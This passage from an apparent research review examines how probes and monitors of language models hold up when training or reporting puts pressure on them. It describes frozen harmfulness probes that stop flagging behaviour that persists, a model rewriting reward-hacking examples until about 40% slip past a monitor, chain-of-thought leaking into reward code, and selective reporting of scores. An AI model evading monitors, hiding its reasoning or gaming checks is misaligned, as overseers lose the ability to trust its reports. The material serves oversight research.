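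*Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* (2026) describes a case where training pushed on probe scores less directly. The researchers built a task with several small objects, on which a model that could solve Push-T succeeded in only 0.3% of trials. Training the model to infer which action led from one latent state to the next raised success to 35% and restored every probe's score, although the probes were not in the loss.

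About two thirds of trials still failed with every probe restored. The study also measured how strongly the latent state responded to actions, and every version of the model that scored below a certain level on this measure failed to plan. A low score was therefore a good sign that the model could not plan, but a high score did not guarantee that it could.

These models learned to control objects from images, and it is unclear how far the results apply to language models. The crucial test of a probe score as a capability indicator would be to train some language models on a world-state probe and others without it, then check whether the same score predicts the same level of skill in both groups. Few such tests have been published.

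### Training language models on probes for harm and honesty

Most studies that train language models on probe scores use probes for traits such as harmfulness, not for world state. The most detailed is *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, from September 2026. Its harmfulness experiments used two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, that generally complied with harmful requests. Its honesty experiments used the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3.

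At each training step, the model wrote responses and one or more linear or nonlinear probes scored the activations for every token. The loss was

L = L_probe + β L_KL

L_probe = average over tokens of Σₖ max(0, 1 + zₖ(h))

zₖ(h) is the score that probe k gives to activations h, and positive scores indicate the unwanted trait. The probe loss is zero when every score is −1 or lower. L_KL penalises the model for moving away from its original answers to ordinary requests, and β sets the strength of that penalty.

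With frozen probes, the probe loss fell to zero, but the models' average harmfulness on 100 harmful requests stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. The activations had shifted so that the old probes no longer classified them as harmful, while the harmful behaviour largely remained. Anyone who relied on the frozen probes' score would have wrongly concluded that training had removed that behaviour.

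When the researchers updated the probes after every training step, harmfulness fell substantially. Honesty, measured as how often Qwen3 avoided contradicting its own stated beliefs under pressure, rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe. The updates reused the original labelled examples, so they needed new activations but no new labels.

The honesty gain is probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers compared many checkpoints on the same 100 prompts and highlighted the best ones, which again selects for noise. With 100 prompts, each score has a standard error of almost 0.05. A rise to 0.75 is too large for this selection to explain, but much of the evidence for 0.63 could be chance. For harmfulness, the researchers also tested the chosen checkpoints on a separate set of requests.

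The models also did not necessarily learn the behaviour a developer would want. At the chosen checkpoints, they explicitly refused at most 1% of harmful requests, and often changed the subject, gave useless answers or produced disrupted text instead. One model responded to a request for bomb-making instructions with a recipe for a "bomb" chicken dish. The honesty training had no such side effect, and the models' responses stayed coherent.

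The researchers then fitted new linear probes to the models trained with updated probes. The new probes had an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness and 0.98 to 0.99 for dishonesty, compared with 0.88 to 0.89 and 0.99 before training, so the traits stayed decodable. But the test examples came from the same source as the probes' training data, so the result mainly shows that the models still distinguished those kinds of text. It is weaker evidence that a probe would catch new forms of harmful behaviour that the training had produced.

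### What happened to toxicity probes

*Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, 2025) compares two ways of using a probe to train Gemma-3-1B, a one-billion-parameter model. In the first, the model wrote five replies to each toxic comment, and a probe picked the least and most toxic. Training then made the model more likely to write replies like the least toxic one and less likely to write replies like the most toxic one. For comparison, Wehner and Fritz trained another model in the same way but picked the replies with a text classifier, whose only input was the words.

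Before training, 23% of replies were toxic. The last three columns of the table give the AUROC of the probes used in training, older probes not used in training, and new probes fitted afterwards.

| What picked the replies | Toxic replies | Probes used in training | Probes kept out | New probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | none | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
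| Ten probes | 15% | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The probes did worst on the model trained without a probe. If this result holds up, keeping a probe out of training is not enough to keep it accurate, since training on behaviour can also change what the probe reads. In a related result, Ravulapalli and Chadha found that a frozen probe lost accuracy during reinforcement learning on a coding reward.

The result comes from one run of each method, though, and Wehner and Fritz warn that their measurements are noisy. Oddly, the new probes did worse than the old ones on the classifier-trained model, which might be due to a shortage of toxic examples. The original probes each used 500 replies, and at a toxicity rate of 11%, only about 55 of those would be toxic.

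The second method used ordinary next-token training on toxic comments and added a frozen probe's estimate of toxicity to the loss. Toxicity rose from 22% to 38% without the probe and to 35% with it, a difference of three replies in the 100 tested. The probes used in training had an AUROC of 0.94 to 0.96, slightly below the 0.97 in the model trained without them, while new probes scored 0.96 to 0.97.

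Wehner and Fritz suggest that training lowered the probe's scores for both toxic and harmless text but left their ranking mostly unchanged. AUROC would then stay high, while a fixed alarm threshold would miss more and more toxic text.

### The dispute over using interpretability in training

Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025) argues that developers should keep interpretability out of training because they need it to detect misbehaviour. They should train only on the model's final output, never on how it reached that output or on what their tools reveal about the process. Otherwise, training will teach the model to defeat the tools. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* quotes an earlier version of this argument from 2022, in which the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky says that training against a detector of bad thoughts favours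 both better thoughts and bad thoughts that are harder to detect.

If a probe's score falls after a model is trained to lower it, the model's behaviour may have improved, or the probe may have stopped detecting the unwanted behaviour. Developers cannot tell which from the score alone, but they can check with another probe that has not influenced training. They need the same check when training raises the score of a capability probe, because the model may have learned the skill or only the representation that raises the score.

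The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda replied in *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals in training* (2026) that all training puts pressure on some imperfect measure of what developers want. He argues that experiments should settle whether this does more damage when the measure comes from activations. Activations might also help with goals that are hard to specify through behaviour, such as doing the right thing for the right reasons. The optimiser usually takes the easiest route to a lower loss, so a probe only has to be harder to defeat than the desired behaviour is to learn.

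Nanda also doubts that probes are reliable enough yet to be the final check on a model. A commenter on the post objected that developers who stop trusting a model's behaviour can check its written reasoning and then its activations, but have nothing left to check if training has distorted the activations too. Nanda answered that activations can be measured in many ways, so if linear probes fail, nonlinear probes or other tools may still work.

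Nanda expected regular refitting to make training on probes more effective but also more damaging, because training would then put pressure on whether the trait could be probed at all. The September 2026 study confirmed that refitting made training more effective, but new probes still worked, so it did not find the predicted damage. However, its training changed only a small set of added weights and penalised large departures from the original model. Longer or stronger training might still produce the damage.

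Nanda guesses that using activations only to improve capabilities would harm safety checks less than using them to make a model behave well. That may be true of checks for deception or other traits, but training on a capability probe still changes how its score relates to the skill, as in the Rubik's cube networks. The better such training works, the more reason a developer has to use it and give up the probe as an indicator.

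Goodfire's *Intentional design* proposes using interpretability to shape what a model learns from each piece of training data, which is also a potential business for the company. *Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, suggests a compromise in which developers evaluate the version of the model from before such training and publish it alongside the new one. The older version is a useful reference for traits, but for capabilities it goes out of date as soon as the newer version learns something else.

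### Fixing the problems a monitor finds

Anthropic says that it never used the features it monitored during Claude Mythos Preview's post-training as a direct training signal, although it sometimes fixed training problems it found by monitoring them.

*Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* argues, by comparison with natural selection, that such fixes still apply some pressure. Developers remove the faults that their tools detect, further training creates new ones, and the missed faults accumulate. Suppose each round of training adds ten faults, and the developer removes the nine that a monitor detects. Just before the repairs in the tenth round, the model has ten new faults and nine that the monitor missed in earlier rounds. The monitor still detects nine of the ten new faults, but only 9 of the 19 present, or 47%.

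The effect is smaller if developers fix the cause of a fault, because that can also remove related faults the monitor missed. Anthropic says it aims to do this. When monitoring reveals a problem, staff build a simple test that recreates it and use that test to develop a fix. They take the training data for the fix from a third source and don't use the original monitoring in the process. The company thinks there is a low risk that Mythos Preview overfitted to its alignment tests.

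A monitor that withstands one attempt to evade it may not withstand many. Anthropic took examples of reward hacking that its training monitor reliably detected and had Mythos Preview rewrite them to be less noticeable. After one attempt, the monitor still rated all of them severe enough to flag. After up to 50 attempts with feedback from the monitor, about 40% fell below that threshold. The monitor is not a probe, and Anthropic considers the 50-attempt test unrealistically harsh because the company does not train against the monitor.

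### When the separation fails without anyone noticing

A rule against training on a measurement works only if the training code implements it correctly. Anthropic's policy is not to train against monitors that read a model's activations or its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. But in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement-learning episodes, an error gave the reward code access to the chain of thought. The affected tasks were graphical computer use, office work, and a small set of science and engineering problems.

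The same error had affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic does not know whether the error significantly changed how Mythos Preview reasons in writing, but thinks it plausibly had some effect on the model's ability to keep secrets or to reason without showing its reasoning. The company also says the errors it found while developing the model reflect "a standard of rigor that would be insufficient for more capable future models".

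*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, points out that this was not the first such incident. A separate error had exposed Opus 4.6's reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training. Redwood credits Anthropic with reporting the problems openly and notes that the company's safety case did not depend heavily on written reasoning.

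Redwood suggests that inspecting 100 random samples of what the reward code received would probably have revealed the larger error. The arithmetic supports this. If 8% of episodes are affected, the chance that a random sample of 100 includes at least one is

1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.98%

A random sample of about 100 episodes has a 1% chance of including an error that affects 0.01% of episodes, and a 95% chance would require about 30,000. The inspector also has to know what to look for. Redwood estimates that noticing the larger error should have taken a few hours, and that building a process to catch such errors before training would have taken a couple of weeks.

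An automated test could cover far more episodes. Redwood proposes changing the written reasoning while leaving the rest of an episode alone, then checking whether the reward changes. A developer could test a probe similarly by replacing its scores with random numbers and checking that the loss and reward stay exactly the same. This would reveal a direct connection to training, but it would miss an engineer who looks at the probe's curve before deciding which of 20 runs to continue. To detect this indirect pressure, the developer would need a record of who saw the scores and what they decided afterwards.

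## How reporting incentives can distort probe results

A probe score can mislead even if nobody trains on it and the network stays the same. Someone has to choose the variable, layer, probe type, labels, baseline, checkpoints and alarm threshold, and each choice can change the published number. If the people choosing would benefit from a particular result, they may settle on the analysis that produces it, often without meaning to deceive anyone.

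### Sixty readings of the same network

Suppose a developer probes one checkpoint at five layers, with four types of probe and three sets of labels. That gives 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 scores. To isolate the effect of chance, assume that the true accuracy is 80% in every case and that each score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest of 60 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 2.32, so the highest score averages

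80 + 2.32 × 2 = 84.6

and the lowest averages 75.4. Both are genuine measurements of the same network, and a report that gave only one of them would contain no false number.

In practice, the errors are correlated because all the probes use the same network and usually the same test examples. If every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the average gap between the highest score and the true value shrinks to 4.6 × √(1 − ρ).

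| Correlation between errors | Distance of the highest score from the truth, in points | Standard error of the average of all 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.6 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| 0.8 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| 0.95 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

When the scores are correlated, researchers have less room to pick a convenient one, but averaging also helps less. If the test examples happened to be easy, all 60 scores are too high, and so is their average.

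The choice of analysis can change a probe's result far more than chance does. Relabelling the squares in Othello-GPT raised a linear probe's accuracy from 75% to 99.6%. The choice of baseline can also change how strong a result looks. Lam-Muir's probe for future answers scored 2.3 times as high as a probe on an untrained network, but only 1.2 times as high as a baseline from answer frequencies. Lam-Muir published both baselines, but a developer who published only the untrained-network baseline would have made a weak signal look strong.

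These choices can also delay an alarm. Suppose the alarm threshold is 80% and the true accuracy is rising by one point a week. A single analysis, chosen in advance, will reach the threshold at about the right time. If the developer always reports the lowest of 60 independent scores, the reported figure will reach it about four and a half weeks late. If the scores have a correlation of 0.8 with one another, the delay is still about two weeks.

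### Who benefits from a low or a high score

A high score for a dangerous capability can lead to extra tests, tighter security or a pause, all of which cost money and give competitors time to catch up. The more seriously a company or government takes a threshold, the more a developer gains from staying below it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), warns that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom.

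Investors and customers, however, like to hear about new capabilities. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and promoting a potential market of $30 trillion. A curve suggesting that the next model had begun to learn a valuable skill would help such a pitch. In the example above, a company could show investors the 84.6 and put the 75.4 in its safety report.

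Developers also have incentives to be careful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that safe practices attract staff, and that other companies copy a practice once candidates cite it as their reason for choosing Anthropic. Anthropic also postponed training its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment, according to Stanton (2026) in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. But Amodei also writes that no one should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, because a single company that defects can put the public at risk.

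Even a clearly worded threshold leaves room for judgement. One of Anthropic's thresholds is whether AI has compressed two years of research progress into one. Claude Mythos Preview improved on earlier models by more than the previous trend predicted, but Anthropic attributed the gains to causes other than AI-accelerated research and concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold. Anthropic was less confident in that conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

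METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). The report relied partly on a survey of how staff used the models, which METR considered weak evidence because of its small sample and framing. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Informed people can therefore disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold, and the developer usually decides first. This does not show that Anthropic chose its evidence to get a convenient answer.

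### Selective reporting on AI benchmarks

The best-documented cases of selective reporting in AI involve tests of behaviour. On the website Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, visitors compare answers from two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better one, and the votes determine a public ranking. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies could test many versions privately and publish only the score they liked. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the period before it released Llama 4. To show how much chance matters, they also submitted two identical copies of one model, which received scores 17 points apart.

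The highest of 27 standard normal draws averages about 2.0, so if 27 equally good versions each had a score with a standard error of 10 points, the best score would be about 20 points too high on average.

LMArena replied that the versions are not equally good, so picking the best one partly rewards real quality. It also argued that new votes after a model's release soon remove any inflation in its score. The second argument is good for a ranking that keeps collecting votes on the same model, but it is weaker for probes, because a score in a safety report does not change unless somebody measures it again.

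Llama 4 also showed how the tested model can differ from the released one. Meta advertised a high Arena ranking for an experimental version tuned for conversation, but the public version later ranked much lower. LMArena changed its rules and said Meta should have made the difference clearer. A developer could do the same with probes by reporting results from a checkpoint saved before the last stage of post-training.

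Scores can stop being comparable even when no one breaks a rule. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) studied 53 language models of 70 million to 70 billion parameters. On two popular tests, one of general knowledge and one of school mathematics, models trained after November 2023 beat older models that had used the same amount of computation. The researchers then gave every model the same extra training on the kind of task in each test, and the newer models' advantage largely disappeared. They don't consider such training malpractice, since it uses knowledge of the task rather than the test questions.

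The equivalent for probes is training on the target variable, as with the Rubik's cube networks. A developer should disclose any such training alongside the score.

### Rules on measurement during training

Of the current rules, the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (July 2025) comes closest to covering probes. Companies can sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories to its safety chapter commit to running light tests during a model's development, at trigger points that they can define by training compute, for example. An appendix lists activations among the things evaluation teams should be able to access where appropriate. But the code doesn't require anyone to measure them, and most of its examples of evaluations, such as benchmarks and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), test behaviour.

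California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess whether a model has reached a dangerous capability threshold. They must also summarise for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. The prohibition might cover a company that knowingly published the lowest of 60 scores, but a company with a plausible reason for its choice of layer would have a strong defence.

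New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, has similar aims and sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting serious incidents. Neither state law mentions activations or sets a schedule for tests during training.

The developers' own frameworks also define thresholds by what a model can do. In its system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic assesses automated research using tasks, a staff survey and the trend in overall capability, and puts its analysis of activations in the separate alignment assessment. Evaluations in the card use the final snapshot of the model unless it states otherwise. But because early signs during training suggested that the model would be very capable, Anthropic held its first 24-hour alignment review before widespread internal use. A probe score would not automatically count as such a sign under any of these rules.

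Six AI companies made more recent commitments in an accord they signed with President Trump in September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary pledge on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The companies have since agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors "to monitor model safety" by 31 December, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, in The Jerusalem Post). They are to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. The controls should monitor models' alignment and keep models from accessing systems in unexpected ways, which could involve reading activations but doesn't have to. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

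Amodei's November 2026 proposal, as Stanton describes it, would go further. Companies would have to assess the risks every time they began training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models, and the government could block training that posed an unacceptable risk. Companies would also have to wait before using a much stronger model to help improve later ones. Amodei writes that the risk of losing control depends partly on how well developers can look inside a model, but none of the five principles in Stanton's account specifies a measurement of activations. The proposal's embedded evaluators, who would have roughly the same access as employees, could examine probe scores if the developer collected them.

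### Fixing the analysis in advance

The simplest remedy for selective reporting is to choose the analysis before seeing the results. In a plan for each probe, the developer would specify the variable, labels, layers, type of probe, baselines, checkpoints and threshold, and what will happen if the score crosses that threshold. A developer who doesn't want to reveal the plan yet can publish its hash instead. Adding a long random number to the plan before computing the hash prevents outsiders from checking guesses about what the plan contains. When the developer later releases the plan and the number, anyone can recompute the hash and compare it with the published one.

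Publishing a hash of the analysis plan fails as a safeguard if the developer publishes hashes of 60 plans and later reveals only the one with the best result. Outsiders therefore need a register that shows how many plans exist for each training run. The developer could also try out analyses privately on a smaller model and register whichever one usually gives low scores. Requiring the plan to list earlier trials would help, although outsiders would need access to internal records to check the list.

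Xun's study of Pythia shows how a fixed plan can limit what a researcher can conclude. Under the plan, Xun could not lower thresholds, change the quantity being measured or add checkpoints afterwards. One hypothesis needed support from a majority of the six model sizes. Only three supported it, one of them by less than a hundred-billionth, so Xun reported no verdict. But the plan couldn't prevent questionable interpretations, such as Xun's recommendation to use saturated probes as early-warning sensors.

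A registered plan can also commit a researcher to a bad method. Lam-Muir registered a rule for classifying learning curves, and it labelled one curve a gradual climb although accuracy stayed close to zero in all 1,643 measurements. The rule relied on the highest score, so one lucky measurement was enough to prevent the curve from being classified as flat. Lam-Muir reported the label, explained why it was wrong and based the interpretation on the raw scores. This is probably the best general policy, because readers can see both what the plan produced and why the researcher departed from it.

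Publishing all 60 scores would let readers see whether the headline figure was typical and whether the conclusion depended on one layer or one set of labels. But the developer would still decide which 60 analyses to run.

### Proving which checkpoint was measured

Hashes can also identify checkpoints. The developer computes a hash of each file when saving it and gives the hash to an outside organisation.

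Xun went further and kept a log in which each entry included a hash of the previous one:

hₖ = H(hₖ₋₁, entryₖ)

The log covered settings, code and mishaps, including a restart after 174 of the 192 tests. Changing an old entry changes every hash after it, but anyone who controls the whole log can recompute those hashes, so an outsider has to hold a copy of the latest one to detect the change. Xun used MD5, an old hash function, and it's easy to construct two different files with the same MD5 hash. MD5 is adequate for catching accidental duplicates, but a developer with a reason to cheat should have to use a stronger function such as SHA-256.

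A matching hash shows that a file hasn't changed since the developer recorded the hash, but not that the reported probe score came from that file, so an evaluator would have to recompute some of the scores. If a developer has misreported the scores for 5 of 100 checkpoints, recomputing a random 20 has a 68% chance of including at least one of those 5. Recomputing 45 raises the chance to 95%. The evaluator should choose the sample only after receiving all the hashes and scores, so that the developer can't prepare just the files that will be checked.

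A hash also doesn't reveal checkpoints that the developer left out. Registering checkpoints at regular intervals makes gaps visible, but the developer could still run a stronger branch of the training and never register it. Detecting that branch would require access to records of what the developer's computers were doing.

### Secret test examples and public methods

If a developer knows the test examples, those examples can leak into training or influence decisions about it. An outside evaluator can keep the examples secret and run the probe itself. But secrecy is hard to maintain because the examples have to be fed into the network, usually on the developer's own machines, where ordinary logs may record them. The evaluator should therefore assume the developer knows any example run on those machines, unless the machines were isolated.

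When a program writes the examples, the two sides can prevent each other from choosing convenient ones. The developer first registers the checkpoint hashes. Each side then commits to a random number by publishing the number's hash. Once both have committed, they reveal their numbers, and the program combines them to generate the examples. Neither side can predict the examples as long as the other chose its number at random and both reveal their numbers.

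Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. Nanda and colleagues corrected the Othello labels by analysing the same network that Li and colleagues had used, and outsiders discovered the faulty Pythia checkpoints. Outsiders can't do this kind of checking if the variable, labels and network are all secret. An evaluator can be wrong about the labels or have its own incentives, such as keeping a large client.

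A dispute about FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems with mostly unpublished solutions, shows how funding can make test material harder to keep secret. In January 2025, its creator, Epoch AI, acknowledged that OpenAI, which had already announced a record score on FrontierMath, had funded the work and had access to many of the problems and solutions. Epoch said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material, a promise the public could not verify, and that Epoch was keeping back a separate set of problems for checking. Epoch also conceded that it should have been more open about the arrangement.

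For most capabilities, the best compromise is to publish the variable, the labelling rules and the code, and keep only the test examples secret. The evaluator can release the examples after the run and write new ones for the next. A developer could still train on the public variable, so the evaluator also needs to see what the training data contained. If the examples are dangerous to release, for instance because they describe unpatched security flaws, a second evaluator could check them in private.

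### Evaluators inside the company

An evaluator who sees only the finished model can't check a curve of probe scores from training. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final checkpoint also misses risks from using a model inside the company, often long before its release. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it is seeking work as an embedded evaluator, but the point about timing holds regardless.

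Anthropic began giving METR this kind of access in October 2026. According to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, the arrangement covers six METR researchers, who have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their publications, but it can require them to remove certain categories of information, including details of model architecture. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess.

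Under the exception for architecture, a company could remove the details that others would need to check a probe analysis, because the layer and the number of activations that a probe reads reveal part of the model's design. An evaluator could still report the score with the layer's position given as a fraction of the network's depth, or state that the result was similar at all the layers it tried.

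The first results show the value and limits of such access. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely give its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could speed up other developers. METR listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know what is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgement about what it means. METR says much of this evidence has several plausible interpretations.

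An evaluator also needs the right to choose which analyses to run. If it may only repeat the developer's probes, it can confirm the arithmetic but won't learn the other 59 scores. Unless a law guarantees access, it can run its own probes only if the developer cooperates.

### Publishing failures

Even if every published result is honest, the published results as a whole can mislead when the failures stay private. Suppose developers test 40 probes as early warnings, and only four of them really work. If the tests detect 80% of the working probes and wrongly approve 5% of the others, they will approve about

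4 × 0.8 + 36 × 0.05 = 3.2 + 1.8 = 5

probes, and 36% of those will be useless. Someone who sees only the five successes has no reason to suspect this. Someone who knows about all 40 tests can work out that chance alone would produce about two successes even if no probe worked.

A register of analysis plans would make missing results visible. Companies might still object that competitors could learn from a list of failed probes what not to try. If companies published the number of failures first and the details a year or two later, they would keep most of their advantage over competitors, and readers could better judge how far to trust the successes.

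Researchers who publish a failure also have to distinguish a probe that gave no warning from a test that couldn't have detected one. Lam-Muir did this when the planned probe curve could not be measured fairly. Smoothing the curve or relaxing the sample requirements would have produced a number, but Lam-Muir rejected both and reported that the question was "not cleanly evaluable". If a developer's safety report recorded the same outcome as "no increase detected", readers would mistake a failed measurement for evidence of safety.
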